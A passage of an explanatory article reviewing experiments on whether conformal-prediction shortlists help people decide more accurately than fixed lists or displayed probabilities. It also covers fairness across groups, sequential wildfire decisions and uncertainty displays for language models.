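People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three-answer lists on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three-answer lists. This is fairly strong evidence that conformal lists help people choose more accurately, even though they contained the right answer slightly less often than the three-answer lists. Conformal lists did not consistently save time.

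On the emotion and name tasks, however, the model alone was still more accurate than people who saw its lists. Only the object task produced complementarity, and on that task people were more accurate than the model even without its lists.

The advantage may come as much from the lists being shorter as from their length indicating uncertainty. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the conformal lists from an average of 2.49 answers to 2.77. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, closer to the result for three-answer lists, although with 50 people per group the drop could be chance. The longer setting produced fewer of the one-answer lists that helped people most. A one-answer list is a recommendation, so part of the benefit comes from recommending a single answer.

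The examples with long lists were also harder for people. Participants who worked without the model's help made more mistakes on those examples. A long list therefore suggests that a case needs more time or a second reader, more than it suggests that the person should take over.

Participants chose from the conformal lists about as often as the lists were said to contain the right answer (95%, 92% and 99% of the time, for stated rates of 94%, 92% and 98%). They chose from the three-answer lists slightly more often, and the researchers suggest that varying a list's length may better communicate when to trust it. But the three-answer lists contained the right answer more often than stated, and participants could have noticed this because they learned the right answer after every question. Matching the overall rate also doesn't show that participants chose outside the list when it lacked the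 right answer.

### Equal coverage, unequal help

If a model is worse at recognising older people, its lists will tend to omit the right answer more often for them. A separate cut-off for each group would fix that, and many researchers treat equal coverage, where lists include the right answer equally often for every group, as the standard of fairness. But in an experiment on disparate impact, Cresswell and colleagues found that equalising coverage can make the lists less equally helpful across groups.

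Each of 600 people judged either occupations from photographs, occupations from written biographies, or emotions from voices. They worked either without help or with lists that used one cut-off for everyone, a separate cut-off for each group, or a method that fixes the lists' average length. All the lists were designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time.

For the photographs, separate cut-offs reduced the largest gap in coverage between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6. But the gap in average list length grew from 0.75 answers to 3.16, because reaching 90% coverage took much longer lists for the groups that were harder to classify. Compared with no help, the odds of a right answer about younger people were 1.34 times as high with one cut-off and 1.37 times as high with separate ones. For older people, the odds were 1.08 times as high with one cut-off but only 0.91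 times as high with separate ones, so the lists made with separate cut-offs may have led to more wrong answers.

The figures for older people could be due to chance, and the researchers did not test whether the overall inequality differed between the two methods. The inequality was larger with separate cut-offs in all three tasks, but this would happen one time in eight if the choice of cut-off made no difference. The explanation is still plausible, because long lists also helped less in the earlier experiments.

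Cresswell and colleagues instead recommend lists of similar length for every group. That advice fits their experiment, in which people could ignore the list. When people must choose from the list, they can't be right more often than it includes the correct answer, so equal lengths could leave the harder groups with more errors that nobody can correct.

### Shortlists or probabilities

A shortlist contains less information than the probabilities it is built from, because different probabilities can produce the same list. In the worked example, a model that gave the four diagnoses 0.34, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.16 would produce the same list of A and B as the original model. But a doctor's best choice between A and B can depend on which probabilities are behind the list. For example, a doctor might be 60% sure of B, based on evidence independent of the model's. With the original probabilities, the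 combined odds of A over B are (0.55/0.25) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.47, so the doctor should switch to A. With the new ones, they are 0.69, so the doctor should stay with B.

An ideal user would never prefer a shortlist to well-calibrated probabilities. The case for a shortlist is that real users misread probabilities, or that the probabilities are wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the relationship between coverage guarantees and what decision makers want "murky". This is fair, since few people specifically want a list that contains the right answer 95% of the time.

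Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared the two kinds of display directly. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The four conditions were no predictions, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, and a conformal list designed to include the correct label 95% of the time. The conformal list ranked labels by the model's confidence but showed no numbers. Everyone could search for other labels.

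Four of each person's images were of the kind the model knew. The other 12 were unfamiliar to it because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the conformal list. The small differences between the displays conceal larger ones in both directions:

| Images | Average length of conformal lists | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
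|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter lists | 8 | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 5 or 28 | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer lists | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

"Easy" and "hard" refer to how well the model did. On the easy unfamiliar images, every display always contained the right label, and the conformal list did worst. This is to be expected, because other answers can only distract when the top answer is always right.

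On the hard unfamiliar images, people did better with conformal lists than with either display of probabilities, but this may be only because the conformal lists contained the right label more often. They contained it for 90% of these images. The top ten contained it for 60% of the images with shorter conformal lists and 20% of those with longer ones, and the top answer was almost never right. Cresswell and colleagues avoided this problem by making both kinds of list contain the right label about equally often.

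The first row is a better test of whether people need the numbers, because the two lists are similar in length. The top ten always contained the right label, and the conformal lists contained it for 90% of the images, yet people scored higher with the conformal lists. The model's first answer was right for only 40% of these images, so its probabilities may have drawn people to the wrong label. But the difference could be due to chance, and each row with a single length is based on only ten images.

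Very long lists helped little. People who had 91 labels to look through did no better than people who had no predictions. For familiar hard images, accuracy was 74% when the conformal list averaged eight labels and 53% when it averaged about 51, although the second group of images may also have been harder for people.

Corrupting the images broke the exchangeability assumption, so high coverage on the unfamiliar images was not guaranteed. Coverage stayed high because the lists grew much longer. In a blog post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), one of the researchers warns that the results are most informative where designers expect coverage to decline gently when conditions change, and doubts that designers would know this in advance. A sharper decline could lead more people to miss the correct label, since 48% of those with conformal lists never chose a label outside them on the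 unfamiliar images, compared with 25% of those who saw the top ten.

### Newer experiments and language models

Shortlists can also help people make a series of decisions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent narrowed the actions available at each step, and the player had to choose from those left. Players with this help did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent alone, although the agent was far better than unaided people.

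Among the experiments on shortlists, this one shows most clearly that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, and it strengthens the argument for making people choose from the list. Unlike a fixed list, the system also adjusted how much choice it left people. The experiment compared the players with people alone and the agent alone, so it can't show whether the players would have done as well with a score beside each action.

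Research on language models has mostly tested ways of showing uncertainty other than shortlists. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that showed people uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for relations within the answer, or for the answer as a whole. Showing uncertainty for tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing it for relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. Detailed displays of uncertainty can thus reduce the checking they should encourage, and a shortlist with a stated guarantee might have the same effect.

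A shortlist can also determine what a model writes about. In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) use a relative of conformal prediction to select possible diagnoses, with a cap on how often the selection misses a true one. A model that reads images and text then writes guidance about only the selected diagnoses. Doctors would have less to read than if the guidance covered every possibility, but they would read nothing about a diagnosis the selection missed.

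None of this work compares a shortlist with well-calibrated probabilities for the same answers, so it doesn't show which of the two people use better. How useful a shortlist is depends heavily on the model. In the tests on medical questions, lists from Jais, the weaker of the two models, reached the 90% target but contained every option for 55% of the English questions and 67% of the Arabic ones. A doctor can take such a list as a sign to look the answer up, but it doesn't narrow the choice.
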